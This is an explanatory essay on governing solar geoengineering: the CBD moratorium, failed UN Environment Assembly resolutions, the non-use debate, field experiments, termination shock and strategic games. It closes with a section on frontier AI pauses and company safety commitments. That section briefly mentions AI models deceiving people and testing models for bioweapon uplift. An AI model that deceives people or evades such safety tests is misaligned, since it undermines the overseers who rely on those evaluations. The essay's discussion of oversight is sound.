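Legal scholars such as Jesse Reynolds have objected that the text is only advice. Paragraph 8 invites governments to consider the guidance that follows, according to their national circumstances and priorities. Paragraph 8(w) is one item in that guidance, although its word "ensure" sounds like a command. A government that ignored 8(w) would not break the treaty for that reason alone, but might still break Article 14 or the general duty to prevent serious harm to other countries.

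Both descriptions can be right. A moratorium need not be legally binding, and the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 was not. But people who hear the word "moratorium" may think the law already forbids deployment. They may also think the restriction applies to every country, though the United States never joined the Convention. Horton and colleagues think that only the United States and China, which is a party to the Convention, could deploy aerosols against strong opposition.

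On the day of the Nagoya decision, Bart Gordon, chair of the US House science committee, published a report that opposed deployment but warned against a moratorium on research. He argued, as quoted in C&EN, that failing to understand all the options would itself threaten biodiversity. Pat Mooney, the head of ETC Group, was pleased that the United Nations had taken up geoengineering because he did not want a small group of scientists to govern it through voluntary guidelines. He was referring to a conference of about 175 people held that year at Asilomar, where biologists had written their own rules for recombinant DNA in 1975.

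### What later conferences did

At their 2012 conference, the parties noted that no geoengineering method yet met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, and that existing international law was an incomplete basis for regulating them. They also asked governments to report what they had done to follow 8(w), but few replied.

The 2016 conference in Cancún repeated the guidance, a step that ETC Group welcomed in *UN Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirms its moratorium on climate-related geoengineering*. In the same decision, the conference said that more research across disciplines was needed on how geoengineering would affect biodiversity and society, so supporters and opponents of research can both quote the decision.

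Since then the parties have repeated the rule without making it clearer or stricter. Their 2024 decision on climate change reaffirmed the precautionary approach to geoengineering, but Climate Action Network complained in *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed* that it lacked strong language on the dangers. At a preparatory meeting in October 2025, campaigners asked for more, but governments only recalled earlier decisions in the preamble, according to Fernández Pradel (2025), in *CBD*.

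The next conference, COP17, met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity published a draft decision that began by reaffirming paragraph 8 of the 2010 decision. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts, and *COP17* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati news agency, reports that they adopted nearly 50 decisions. Countries argued mostly about money for protecting nature. The 2010 guidance most likely remains unchanged, and the global regulatory system it mentions still does not exist.

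### Two failures at the UN Environment Assembly

The UN Environment Assembly, open to all 193 UN members, seemed a promising place to start building such a system. It normally adopts resolutions by consensus. In March 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries, including Mexico, Senegal and New Zealand, asked it to commission an assessment of geoengineering methods, their risks and the options for governing them. The proposal would not have permitted or prohibited any of these methods.

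The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed Switzerland's draft resolution on geoengineering, arguing that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, was already going to cover the subject. Sikina Jinnah and Simon Nicholson, who reconstructed the negotiations in *The Hidden Politics of Climate Engineering* (2019), found that the European Union wanted the text to mention precaution, while the United States did not want language that might restrict its future choices. Some delegates also disliked treating carbon removal and sunlight reflection as one subject, since many countries' climate plans already relied on carbon removal. Switzerland withdrew the draft.

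Switzerland tried again in February 2024 with a narrower proposal that dealt only with solar geoengineering. It first wanted a group of experts to examine the subject, but as opposition grew it reduced this to a collection of existing scientific information. This time many of the objections came from countries that wanted tighter restrictions. African environment ministers had called in 2023 for an international mechanism to prevent the use of solar geoengineering, and the African Group wanted the resolution to reflect this. Colombia, Mexico, Fiji and Vanuatu took a similar view. They feared that a new expert process would make the technology look like a normal climate policy. The United States wanted to keep research open and would not accept a text that favoured non-use, and Saudi Arabia and Japan also resisted that wording. Switzerland withdrew this proposal too.

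The draft resolution lost the African Group's support because it left out any reference to non-use, but including one would have lost the support of the United States. A two-thirds vote might have passed a resolution over US opposition, but that resolution would have had little influence on the United States, which was unusually likely to be able to deploy geoengineering.

The Assembly has met once since then, in December 2025. Lazard, writing in November 2026, still counts only two proposed resolutions on the subject, neither adopted. The UN Environment Programme, which serves the Assembly, went further on its own in May 2026, when it published a working paper concluding that solar geoengineering was not currently a viable response to climate change but that continued research under globally coordinated oversight was prudent.

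### The case for non-use

Opponents of solar geoengineering research want governments to rule the technology out. Frank Biermann and other academics argued for this in *Solar Geoengineering: The Case for an International Non-Use Agreement* (2022), and hundreds of scholars have since signed a related open letter. Governments that joined would make five commitments, according to the campaign Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. They would prohibit public funding for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments and refuse patents. They would also promise not to deploy technologies developed by others and not to support the technology in international institutions.

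The campaign's main objection is political. Its supporters argue that no existing institution could govern the world's temperature fairly, and that better climate models would not change this. They also expect oil producers and reluctant governments to use the prospect of cheap cooling as an excuse to delay cutting emissions.

The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises a newer legal version of the argument, which the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and an international group of colleagues published that November. International courts have recently confirmed that states must act with due diligence to prevent climate harm, and precaution is part of this duty. Precaution normally restrains an activity until evidence shows its risks are acceptable. But no small test can show how a layer of aerosols would affect the climate or ecosystems, and a large enough test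 would expose people to the risks it was meant to measure. Because the evidence cannot be obtained safely, the restraint has to be permanent. The group would forbid development, outdoor experiments and deployment, but allow ordinary climate research.

Simple statistics support this strong claim about testing. Suppose a region's monsoon rainfall typically varies by 10% from year to year, and cooling the planet reduces the average by 3%. To distinguish this reduction from chance with reasonable confidence, scientists would have to compare about 90 years of rainfall before deployment with 90 years after it. For a 10% reduction, they would need about eight years of each. Even after full-scale deployment, people might therefore be unable to tell whether it had caused moderate drying.

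The legal steps are easier to dispute. The International Court of Justice did not rule on solar geoengineering in its 2025 opinion on climate change, so the conclusion that due diligence requires non-use is the Amsterdam group's own inference. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea came closer in 2024, when it said that marine geoengineering would break the law if it turned one type of pollution into another. As with the precautionary principle in general, much also depends on which danger is considered first. Warming is itself serious damage, so the Rio Declaration could also support measures to limit it. The group replies that cooling the planet should not count as such a measure because it would hide warming without dealing with its cause.

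### The case for research and conditional limits

Few supporters of research want to deploy geoengineering now. In *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (2013), Edward Parson and David Keith, a physicist who has long worked on solar geoengineering, proposed two limits. Governments would declare a moratorium on any intervention above a high threshold, while experiments below a much lower threshold could go ahead under ordinary research rules.

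They suggested a high threshold of, for example, a 0.01 watt per square metre change in the Earth's energy balance. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes this balance by about 3.7 watts per square metre, or 370 times as much. Their lower threshold was one millionth of a watt per square metre, far too small to affect the climate. Experiments between the two would need rules that governments had yet to write. These limits are much clearer than the CBD's "controlled setting", but they cover only the effect on the planet's temperature. A release could fall below the lower limit and still harm nearby wildlife or alarm residents.

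Other bodies have since recommended similar combinations. In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former leaders and senior officials, called for a moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments, along with more research and international discussion. In 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed an EU-wide moratorium on use, with a review of the evidence every five to ten years, which would keep the moratorium from continuing indefinitely without being reconsidered.

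The main reason for research is that warming may cause more suffering than the side effects of cooling. Keith and three colleagues estimated in 2024 that reducing global temperature by 1 °C with aerosols would prevent about 400,000 deaths a year from heat and cold, more than ten times as many as it would cause through air pollution and ozone loss. Hot, poor countries would benefit most. But the study leaves out war, badly managed deployment and a sudden stop, which opponents fear most. The opponents' best reply is that better climate models will not reduce these political dangers, while each new programme will give more researchers, companies and officials a reason to continue.

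Parson and four colleagues argued in 2024 that the non-use proposal would suppress knowledge that governments may need. Their strongest argument is that democracies with active campaigners and independent universities would probably follow an agreement not to do research, while a government preparing to deploy could stay out or work in secret. A country that complied would then know less than its rival, as the United States discovered when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in 1961. If a future government began cooling the planet, other countries would need their own experts to work out what it was doing.

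In the earlier worked example, waiting for research was better than never deploying if governments learned the truth and acted on it, but worse if they deployed regardless of what the research found. Supporters of research believe governments can learn enough and will follow the evidence at least some of the time. The Amsterdam group believes the decisive evidence cannot be obtained and research will create pressure to deploy anyway. If the group is right, ruling out deployment from the start is the better choice. Both sides would accept a halt to deployment today, but governments have not agreed even to that, because each side fears what the wording of an agreement would imply about research.

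### The balloon flight that Sweden stopped

While governments disagreed, others made decisions about particular projects. Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) at Harvard University. A balloon with propellers would rise to about 20 km and release up to two kilograms of a powder such as calcium carbonate. It would then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved and changed the chemistry of the air.

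The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in June 2021, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the whole project was a step towards a dangerous technology. Swedish environmental groups joined the objection. The project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted the public in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was due to launch the balloon, withdrew. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without having released any particles.

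No law had forbidden the flight, and the CBD's research exception might well have covered the later release. Supporters of SCoPEx thought a harmless test had been stopped because of fears about something else. But the Saami Council had correctly understood that the researchers wanted the data to help people judge solar geoengineering, so it was reasonable to debate that purpose before the first launch.

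### Make Sunsets and Mexico's response

In 2022 Luke Iseman, a co-founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, released two weather balloons in the Mexican state of Baja California, each containing a few grams of sulfur dioxide. He had not asked anyone's permission, and because the balloons carried no instruments, he could not show that they had reached the stratosphere. The company began selling "cooling credits" at $10 each, claiming that one gram of sulfur dioxide would offset the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

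In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, citing the lack of consultation and the CBD's 2010 moratorium. The moratorium was advisory, but it had some influence on a government that wanted a reason to act. It is unclear whether the announcement ever became binding law. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, where the rules mainly required it to report them. By April 2025, when the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of its activities, the company had launched more than 100 balloons.

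The balloons have no measurable effect on the climate. If each carried two kilograms of sulfur dioxide, which is half sulfur by weight, the smallest programme that Horton and colleagues describe, at a million tonnes of sulfur a year, would need a billion balloons annually. The episode matters more because it showed that a few people could sell a planetary intervention without a scientific review, and that they could continue by moving across one border.

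### State bans in America

In April 2024, Tennessee became the first American state to ban geoengineering. Its law forbids releasing chemicals into the air for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025, and offenders in Florida face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Legislators in many other states have introduced similar bills.

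Some supporters of these laws worry about real proposals to cool the climate. Others believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that the trails behind ordinary aircraft are part of a secret spraying programme. The Florida law also covers cloud seeding, a local and much older method of trying to produce rain.

These state bans are binding, unlike the CBD decision, but they are poorly suited to the problem. They can stop a start-up from launching balloons within the state, but not keep out aerosols that another country puts into the stratosphere. Most have neither a research exception nor a condition for lifting them. A researcher in Tennessee who wanted to release a harmless amount of salt into a cloud would have to go elsewhere or persuade the legislature to change the law.

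### A public programme and a private company

Britain has chosen to fund geoengineering experiments through its research agency, ARIA. Five of the first projects, announced in May 2025, included possible outdoor tests, such as thickening Arctic sea ice with pumped seawater and brightening clouds with sea salt. In another test, a balloon would carry tiny mineral samples into the stratosphere, expose them to the conditions there and bring them back without releasing any. ARIA requires an environmental assessment and local consultation before each outdoor test, and says the tests must have only temporary effects and release no toxic substances.

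These rules closely resemble the CBD's exception for small studies, although campaigners dispute that open-air tests take place in a controlled setting. The British government says it does not support deployment. ARIA's programme was still running in 2026, and its results are likely to be public, which would make it easier for other governments to check what Britain is learning.

Stardust Solutions, a company founded by former Israeli government scientists, is developing its own reflective particle and equipment to disperse and monitor it. In October 2025 it raised $60 million from private investors, bringing its total to about $75 million, roughly the budget of ARIA's entire programme. It planned to begin outdoor tests as early as April 2026, and according to press reports, it projected deployment in the 2030s in an early pitch to investors. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, has said it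 would deploy only if governments asked it to and under rules they set.

That promise does not specify how many governments would have to ask. A contract with one capable state would satisfy it, even if most of the world objected. Stardust could also make deployment easier for a state that has suitable aircraft but no particle of its own, though the state would still need a large fleet. Stardust's investors can expect a good return only if somebody eventually buys the technology. DuPont came to have an interest in the CFC phase-out because it could make money from replacements, but Stardust has little to gain from a finding that nobody should cool the planet. Stardust says that its particle is safe and that it will submit its work to independent review. Outside scientists can test the safety claim only if the company gives them the particle's full composition and enough material to study.

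## Solar geoengineering: why it would be hard to stop once started

Stardust has promised not to cool the planet until governments ask it to, but a government that accepted the offer might find it very hard to stop. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) explains that particles stay in the stratosphere for only 12 to 18 months. By contrast, about 40% of the carbon dioxide released today will still be in the air after a century, and about a quarter after a thousand years. Someone would therefore have to keep replacing the particles for as long as people wanted to mask the warming that this carbon dioxide causes.

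The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. It cooled the planet by more than half a degree Celsius for nearly two years, according to BGR's *Study Shows That Launching Anti-Solar Spray Into Space Might Solve Heat Waves*. No termination shock followed, because greenhouse gases had accumulated for only two years while the aerosols offset their warming. Far more could accumulate during fifty years of deliberate cooling.

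### The first ten years after a sudden stop

A simple climate model can estimate how fast the planet would warm if aerosol injection stopped after keeping it 1 °C cooler for fifty years. The model divides the Earth into a layer of air, land and upper ocean that responds within a few years, and a deep-ocean layer that responds over centuries. Olivier Geoffroy and colleagues fitted it to sixteen full climate models in 2013. With their average values, and aerosols that thin out over about a year, roughly 0.2 °C of the masked warming would return within two years, a little over 0.5 °C within five, and about 0.8 °C within ten. New emissions would add perhaps another 0.2 or 0.3 °C, bringing the decade's warming to about 1 °C, roughly four times the current rate.

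Andy Jones and colleagues compared eleven full climate models in *The Impact of Abrupt Suspension of Solar Radiation Management* (2013). In the simulations, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year for fifty years, ending 64% above its starting level, while the modellers dimmed the Sun just enough to offset its warming effect. They then restored full sunlight and ran the models for another twenty years. In all eleven, temperature and rainfall rose quickly and sea ice shrank, with the fastest warming on land and near the poles. The models disagreed about which regions would become wetter or drier, and about the effect on plant growth. The experiment was harsher than reality because carbon dioxide is now rising by only about 0.6% a year and real aerosols would take months to disappear.

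In *Potentially Dangerous Consequences for Biodiversity of Solar Geoengineering Implementation and Termination* (2018), Christopher Trisos and colleagues studied what would happen to wildlife if aircraft released 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year from 2020 to 2070 and then stopped. They calculated how fast a species would have to move to stay at the same temperature. For example, if it is 1 °C cooler 100 km nearer the pole, warming of 0.1 °C a year means moving 10 km a year. After the releases stopped, the median speed was above 10 km a year on both land and sea. In the places richest in species, the speed was more than twice what recent or projected climate change requires. In some forests and grasslands, suitable temperatures and suitable rainfall also moved in different directions, so a species could not follow both. Many animals and plants can survive some years outside their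 usual climate, so these speeds are a better measure of the pressure on species than of how many would go extinct.

Both studies assumed that nobody would restart the injections. Francisco Estrada of the National Autonomous University of Mexico has since asked how likely an interruption can be before the programme does more harm than good. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Il termination shock può aggravare i danni climatici* describes his economic model, in which damage depends on the speed of warming as well as the amount. In it, median warming reaches 4.5 °C by 2100 if emissions continue unchecked, and an uninterrupted programme that holds warming to about 2.8 °C halves the economic damage. But a sudden stop could cause more damage than never cooling the planet. The programme is worthwhile only if the chance of an interruption is a fraction of a percent each year or the exit takes more than fifteen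 years.

That standard is demanding for something that must run for generations. A 0.3% annual risk of interruption means a 26% chance of at least one interruption in a century, and a 1% annual risk means a 63% chance. If governments also cut emissions sharply, an annual risk of up to 10% could be tolerable, because an interruption would bring back much less warming.

### Can back-up aircraft prevent the shock?

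Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that researchers had studied how bad a sudden stop would be but not how likely it was. Because aerosols thin out over months, operators would have time to resume before much warming returned. Spare aircraft at several sites could replace those lost to accidents, terrorism or natural disasters. The prospect of rapid warming would also give governments a strong reason to restart. Parker and Irvine conclude that, with back-up equipment and an agreement among a few powerful countries, a programme could survive all but the most extreme catastrophes.

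There is a strong argument that the ability to act alone, which creates the free-driver problem, also protects against a sudden stop. If one state can start cooling the planet alone, one state can also restart it, so a lasting stop requires every capable state to be unable or unwilling to act. But a state without a suitable fleet could not build one in a few months, so several countries would have to keep expensive aircraft ready for decades without using them.

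Back-ups also help only if they don't all fail together. Suppose three countries each have a full fleet, and each fleet has a 2% chance of being out of action in a given year. If the failures are independent, all three fleets will be out of action together about once in 125,000 years. But if there is also a 1% chance each year of a war that grounds all three, the annual risk is slightly over 1%, which is too high by Estrada's standard unless emissions fall sharply. More aircraft would not reduce the risk from war. Such a war would also bring rapid warming to people already struggling to recover, which Seth Baum and colleagues called a "double catastrophe" in 2013.

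Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, is more sceptical about the equipment. "Anything built by humans and operated by humans can fail," he told The Wire China (2022), giving the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima reactor as examples. His point is compatible with Parker and Irvine's plan, which allows for individual failures and is meant to keep them from ending the whole programme.

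It is harder to protect the programme against a government that wants it to stop. Möller and Young (2026) point out in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* that models of a well-run programme assume at least 100 years of cooperation. As scholars of international relations, they think researchers should start by assuming rivalry instead. The state running the aerosol programme could coerce other states by threatening to end it. Carrying out the threat would hurt that state too, but nuclear powers also make threats that would devastate them if carried out.

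Other countries could protect themselves against this threat by keeping their own fleets. But aircraft that can replace the existing aerosols can also add more, so rivals might see a back-up fleet as preparation to take control. Parker and Irvine are probably right that technical failure alone would seldom cause a termination shock. Their argument is weaker for a war or a deliberate withdrawal, and the agreement they envisage among a few powerful countries would have to outlast many changes of government.

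### A planned exit

Phasing out solar geoengineering gradually would avoid a sudden jump in temperature, but the warming it had masked could still return. If governments phased out 1 °C of cooling over fifty years, they would add about 0.2 °C of warming per decade to any other temperature change. Over fifteen years, they would add almost 0.7 °C per decade. To end the programme without letting the warming return, they would first have to remove the carbon dioxide that causes it.

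Warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so reversing 1 °C would mean removing about 2,200 billion tonnes. The table shows how long governments would have to keep masking warming if they were already hiding 1 °C:

| Net carbon dioxide per year | How long the masking must last |
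|---|---|
| 40 billion tonnes emitted, about today's level | No end, and the amount needed grows by 0.18 °C per decade |
| Zero | Centuries, at about 1 °C |
| 2.2 billion tonnes removed | About 1,000 years |
| 10 billion tonnes removed | About 220 years |
| 20 billion tonnes removed | About 110 years |

The Carnegie Endowment estimates that people now remove a total of 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide each year, mostly by planting trees. Even the row that uses this figure assumes that emissions have already stopped or that further removal balances them.

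These figures explain much of the disagreement about how dangerous termination shock is. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, puts warming at 1.4 °C in 2025 and about 2 °C by 2050 on current policies. Holding it at 1.5 °C would require masking 0.5 °C of warming in 2050. A sudden stop would bring back about 0.4 °C in a decade, which is serious but much less than in the worst cases. In September 2026 David Keith said that a quarter of a century of research had found "no showstoppers", according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). He was referring to relatively small amounts of cooling, which would stay small only if emissions fell.

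Garard and fellow climate scientists warn in *Honest dialogue is needed to help build consensus around solar radiation modification* that without rapid emission cuts, later generations may have no choice but to continue solar geoengineering. Estrada calls a related difficulty a governance paradox: a world that cooperated well enough to run the programme safely could probably also have cut its emissions. This suspicion is reasonable, but the two tasks differ because a few rich states could pay for aircraft, whereas cutting emissions requires changes in almost every country.

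A planned exit would also complicate Weitzman's voting rule. If a quarter of the votes could end a large programme at once, a minority could impose a termination shock on everyone. The rule would need to limit how fast the level of geoengineering may fall.

### Who would control the level?

A single rogue actor is unlikely to take control, according to a researcher whose work appears in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026). A group of powerful states is more plausible. Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira modelled such groups in *Strategic Incentives for Climate Geoengineering Coalitions to Exclude Broad Participation* (2013). They used climate simulations to estimate how different amounts of cooling would affect each region. They assumed that a coalition could deploy only if its members had enough combined power, and that it would choose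 the amount of cooling that was best for them.

They found that members want the coalition to be just powerful enough to deploy and no larger. In the earlier example, nations A to E prefer cooling levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8. If C, D and E together had enough power to deploy and decided by majority vote, they would choose level 3. If they admitted A and B, a majority of the five would reduce the level to 2, so D and E would vote to keep them out. In agreements to cut emissions, by contrast, members want everyone to join.

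The small group of powerful states that Parker and Irvine consider resilient would therefore have reason to stay small, and the countries it excluded would have reason to resist. One way to resist is counter-geoengineering, which *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker et al., 2018) defines as using technology to cancel the effect of someone else's cooling. A country might warm the planet, for example by releasing a powerful greenhouse gas, or try to neutralise the aerosols themselves. The threat might deter a state from acting alone, but it could also make relations between states less stable. If a country managed to neutralise the aerosols quickly, it would itself cause a termination shock.

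Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz analysed this threat with game theory in *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (2019). In their model, the free driver no longer gets the temperature it prefers, and the outcome depends on how far apart the countries' preferred temperatures are. They may cooperate on a level of cooling, which leaves them better off. They may agree to a moratorium on both technologies, which can be better or worse than the free-driver outcome. Or one may keep cooling while the other keeps warming, so both pay for a contest that harms them.

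### Experiments with paid volunteers

Economists can't observe how governments would share control of the climate, so they have tested parts of these theories in games. In *Solar Geoengineering May Lead to Excessive Cooling and High Strategic Uncertainty* (2020), Anna Lou Abatayo and colleagues had each volunteer play a country with its own preferred level of cooling. The groups cooled more than was best for them overall, as Weitzman's theory predicts. In another version, players could counteract each other's cooling, which led to heavy losses and very unequal earnings, and larger groups did worse than pairs.

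*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate experiment that tested the common fear that the prospect of cheap cooling will make people do less to cut emissions. The experiment put 120 students at a university in North Carolina in groups of three, which changed every round. In each of 15 rounds, a player had 100 units of play money and could invest any of it in cutting emissions, which reduced everyone's losses. From the sixth round, 57 of the students could also choose a level of geoengineering after seeing how much their group had invested. Geoengineering cost nothing, and the highest level anyone in the group chose applied to all three.

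Students with the geoengineering option invested an average of 41 units in cutting emissions, against 33 for those without it. They also chose about 25% more cooling than was best for the group, and in about four cases out of five the player who wanted the most cooling, the "free driver", was responsible. Cherry and colleagues suggest that students with the option invested more because cutting emissions gave the free driver less reason to cool. However, both sets of students had invested about 48 units in the first five rounds, so investment fell in both, and the geoengineering option only made it fall less.

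The result is evidence against the idea that people automatically relax when they hear of a technical fix. It is weaker evidence about real climate policy, because the students could not talk to each other, knew exactly what geoengineering would do, and did not represent oil companies that would profit from delay. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, later varied how well the technology worked and how certain its effects were, and again found that geoengineering generally increased cooperation.

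These games and coalition models also assume that each player wants only a particular climate. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid*, an essay on badly run deployments, objects that states might have other motives, such as national security or commercial advantage. Role-play exercises can include those motives.

### The negotiation exercises reported in 2026

TecnoAndroid's *Geoingegneria solare, a Londra un gioco di guerra finisce male* describes one such exercise, held one day in September at Queen Mary University of London. Danielle Young, who co-wrote the essay on conflict and competition, organised it. Several dozen scientists, military officers, former officials and experts on international relations played governments, campaign groups, Indigenous groups and companies. They met as an emergency UN committee at three points in the story, the last two set in September 2027 and September 2028.

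The American and Chinese players refused to sign anything that would limit research in their national interest or help the other side. The Russian players then received a fake intelligence report about an aircraft near the Bering Strait that seemed to belong to a secret American programme. The Americans called the report disinformation and began to suspect China, which had asked for a clause against retroactive sanctions and had offered to exchange technology with the SpaceX player. Accusations multiplied until countries walked out. The Canadian player called the result a humiliating defeat, while Jeffrey Nielsen, a US Army officer on the American team, called it a huge victory. Young then revealed that China had not been running an experiment.

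In later rounds, news of climate disasters barely changed anyone's position, and players often ignored the scientific evidence, according to Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026). A fictional campaign group funded by the fossil fuel industry claimed to support independent research while making cooperation harder.

The London session was the first of a series and was probably one of the three simulations that ARIA reported in November, since Young also led those. The failures to agree are therefore not independent evidence that agreement is impossible. The organisers wrote the fake report and invented the industry-funded group, so some of the mistrust was built into the game. The players also had two days and lost nothing when talks failed, whereas the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated for almost five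 years before signing the 1963 test ban.

An exercise like this can still reveal problems that a model would miss. The players showed how a false report that nobody could check could end talks, even though the suspected country had done nothing. Legal Planet's *What if someone just does it?* (2021) compares such exercises to military and emergency planning, which tries to prepare people for a crisis unlike the last one. The organisers could run the game several times with and without the false report to find out how much it mattered.

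The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) draws on four scenarios set in 2036, which more than 250 people helped to develop, and a separate assessment by 22 experts. In one scenario, one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere and nobody can verify the claim. In another, a company prepares a large outdoor test. The think tank concludes that independent monitoring would be useful whatever a country thinks of geoengineering. The experts found deployment defensible only alongside faster emission cuts and a credible way to end it.

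An earlier exercise shows how much depends on what players assume. *A Scenario of Solar Geoengineering Governance* (Schenuit, Gilligan and Viswamohanan, 2021) describes a game in which two teams, 16 people in all, advised the same group of great powers. In the scenario, set in 2040, nine countries, including India, Nigeria and Australia, had just revealed a secret aerosol programme. It changed the Earth's energy balance by 0.1 watt per square metre, ten times the level above which Parson and Keith had proposed a moratorium. The nine countries would expand it after two years unless the world agreed on a programme.

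The two teams read the same scenario but disagreed about how much power the great powers would still have in 2040. One team saw a threat to the great powers' position and proposed acting through the Security Council, secretly offering India a permanent seat there if it left the coalition, and developing counter-geoengineering. The other team thought the great powers could no longer dictate terms. It proposed a temporary joint body that would seek consensus on the level of cooling, gradually open itself to all countries, and guard against termination shock if the programme grew.

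## Frontier AI: pauses and withdrawals from 2023 to 2026

Hundreds of millions of people already use frontier AI systems, whereas nobody has yet deliberately cooled the planet. Since 2023, companies, and in one case a national regulator, have paused or withdrawn several frontier systems. Most pauses lasted days or weeks, and the company that began a pause usually decided when to end it.

A company can pause one stage of developing an AI model while the others continue. In pretraining, usually the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for completing tasks, such as fixing a computer program. The company tests the result, often uses it internally for a while, and then releases it to customers.

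### The open letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months, during which all laboratories would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and write shared safety rules. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company less than four months later.

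No laboratory adopted the pause. It was meant to include every key developer, so any one of them could cite another as a reason to carry on, and none could check what the others were training. OpenAI was the only company that had released a model as capable as GPT-4, so a pause above that threshold would have held it back while its rivals caught up. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have done part of what the signatories wanted without agreeing to it.

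Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a six-month pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra months. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. As noted earlier, waiting has little value if it teaches nothing. But governments could have used the time to draft rules and train inspectors, which did not require more powerful models. Six months would still have been short for that, since the European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act.

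### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a software fault had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The authority also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day.

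In April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data in training, and offer a way to correct or delete false information about them. It also had to ask users in Italy to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, but it could add a fuller system for checking ages later. OpenAI made the other changes and restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

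Italy succeeded where the letter had failed because one regulator had legal power over a market OpenAI wanted to keep, and because the company could meet the conditions in a few weeks. But the conditions concerned privacy, so OpenAI did not have to show that GPT-4 was safe. It could also keep developing its models elsewhere.

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT also provided early evidence of dependence, only four months after the product's launch. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of the recovery may have come from programmers regaining access.

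### Pledges to pause and their exceptions

Several companies kept developing AI but promised to pause if their systems became too dangerous. Anthropic published the first detailed promise of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of danger and the safeguards for each, and committed Anthropic to delaying training or release if the safeguards were not ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

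In February 2025, Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet after safety staff warned Amodei that it might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg. Anthropic's policy required stronger protection for a model that gave significant help to someone with basic technical knowledge. Amodei held the model back for almost a week of tests, although competitors were about to release theirs and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. In the tests, the model proved less capable than the staff had feared, and the company released it. The delay was probably easier to begin and end because the policy set out in writing what would trigger it and what would lift it. But Anthropic wrote the policy, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

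The promises had exceptions. In a 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival built equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI included a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

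A clause like this is reasonable for one company. If a dangerous system is already on sale, a second one adds less harm, and a company that holds back loses customers and influence. But when every company has the same clause, the least careful one can release all the others from their promises, which gives it much the same power as the free driver in geoengineering.

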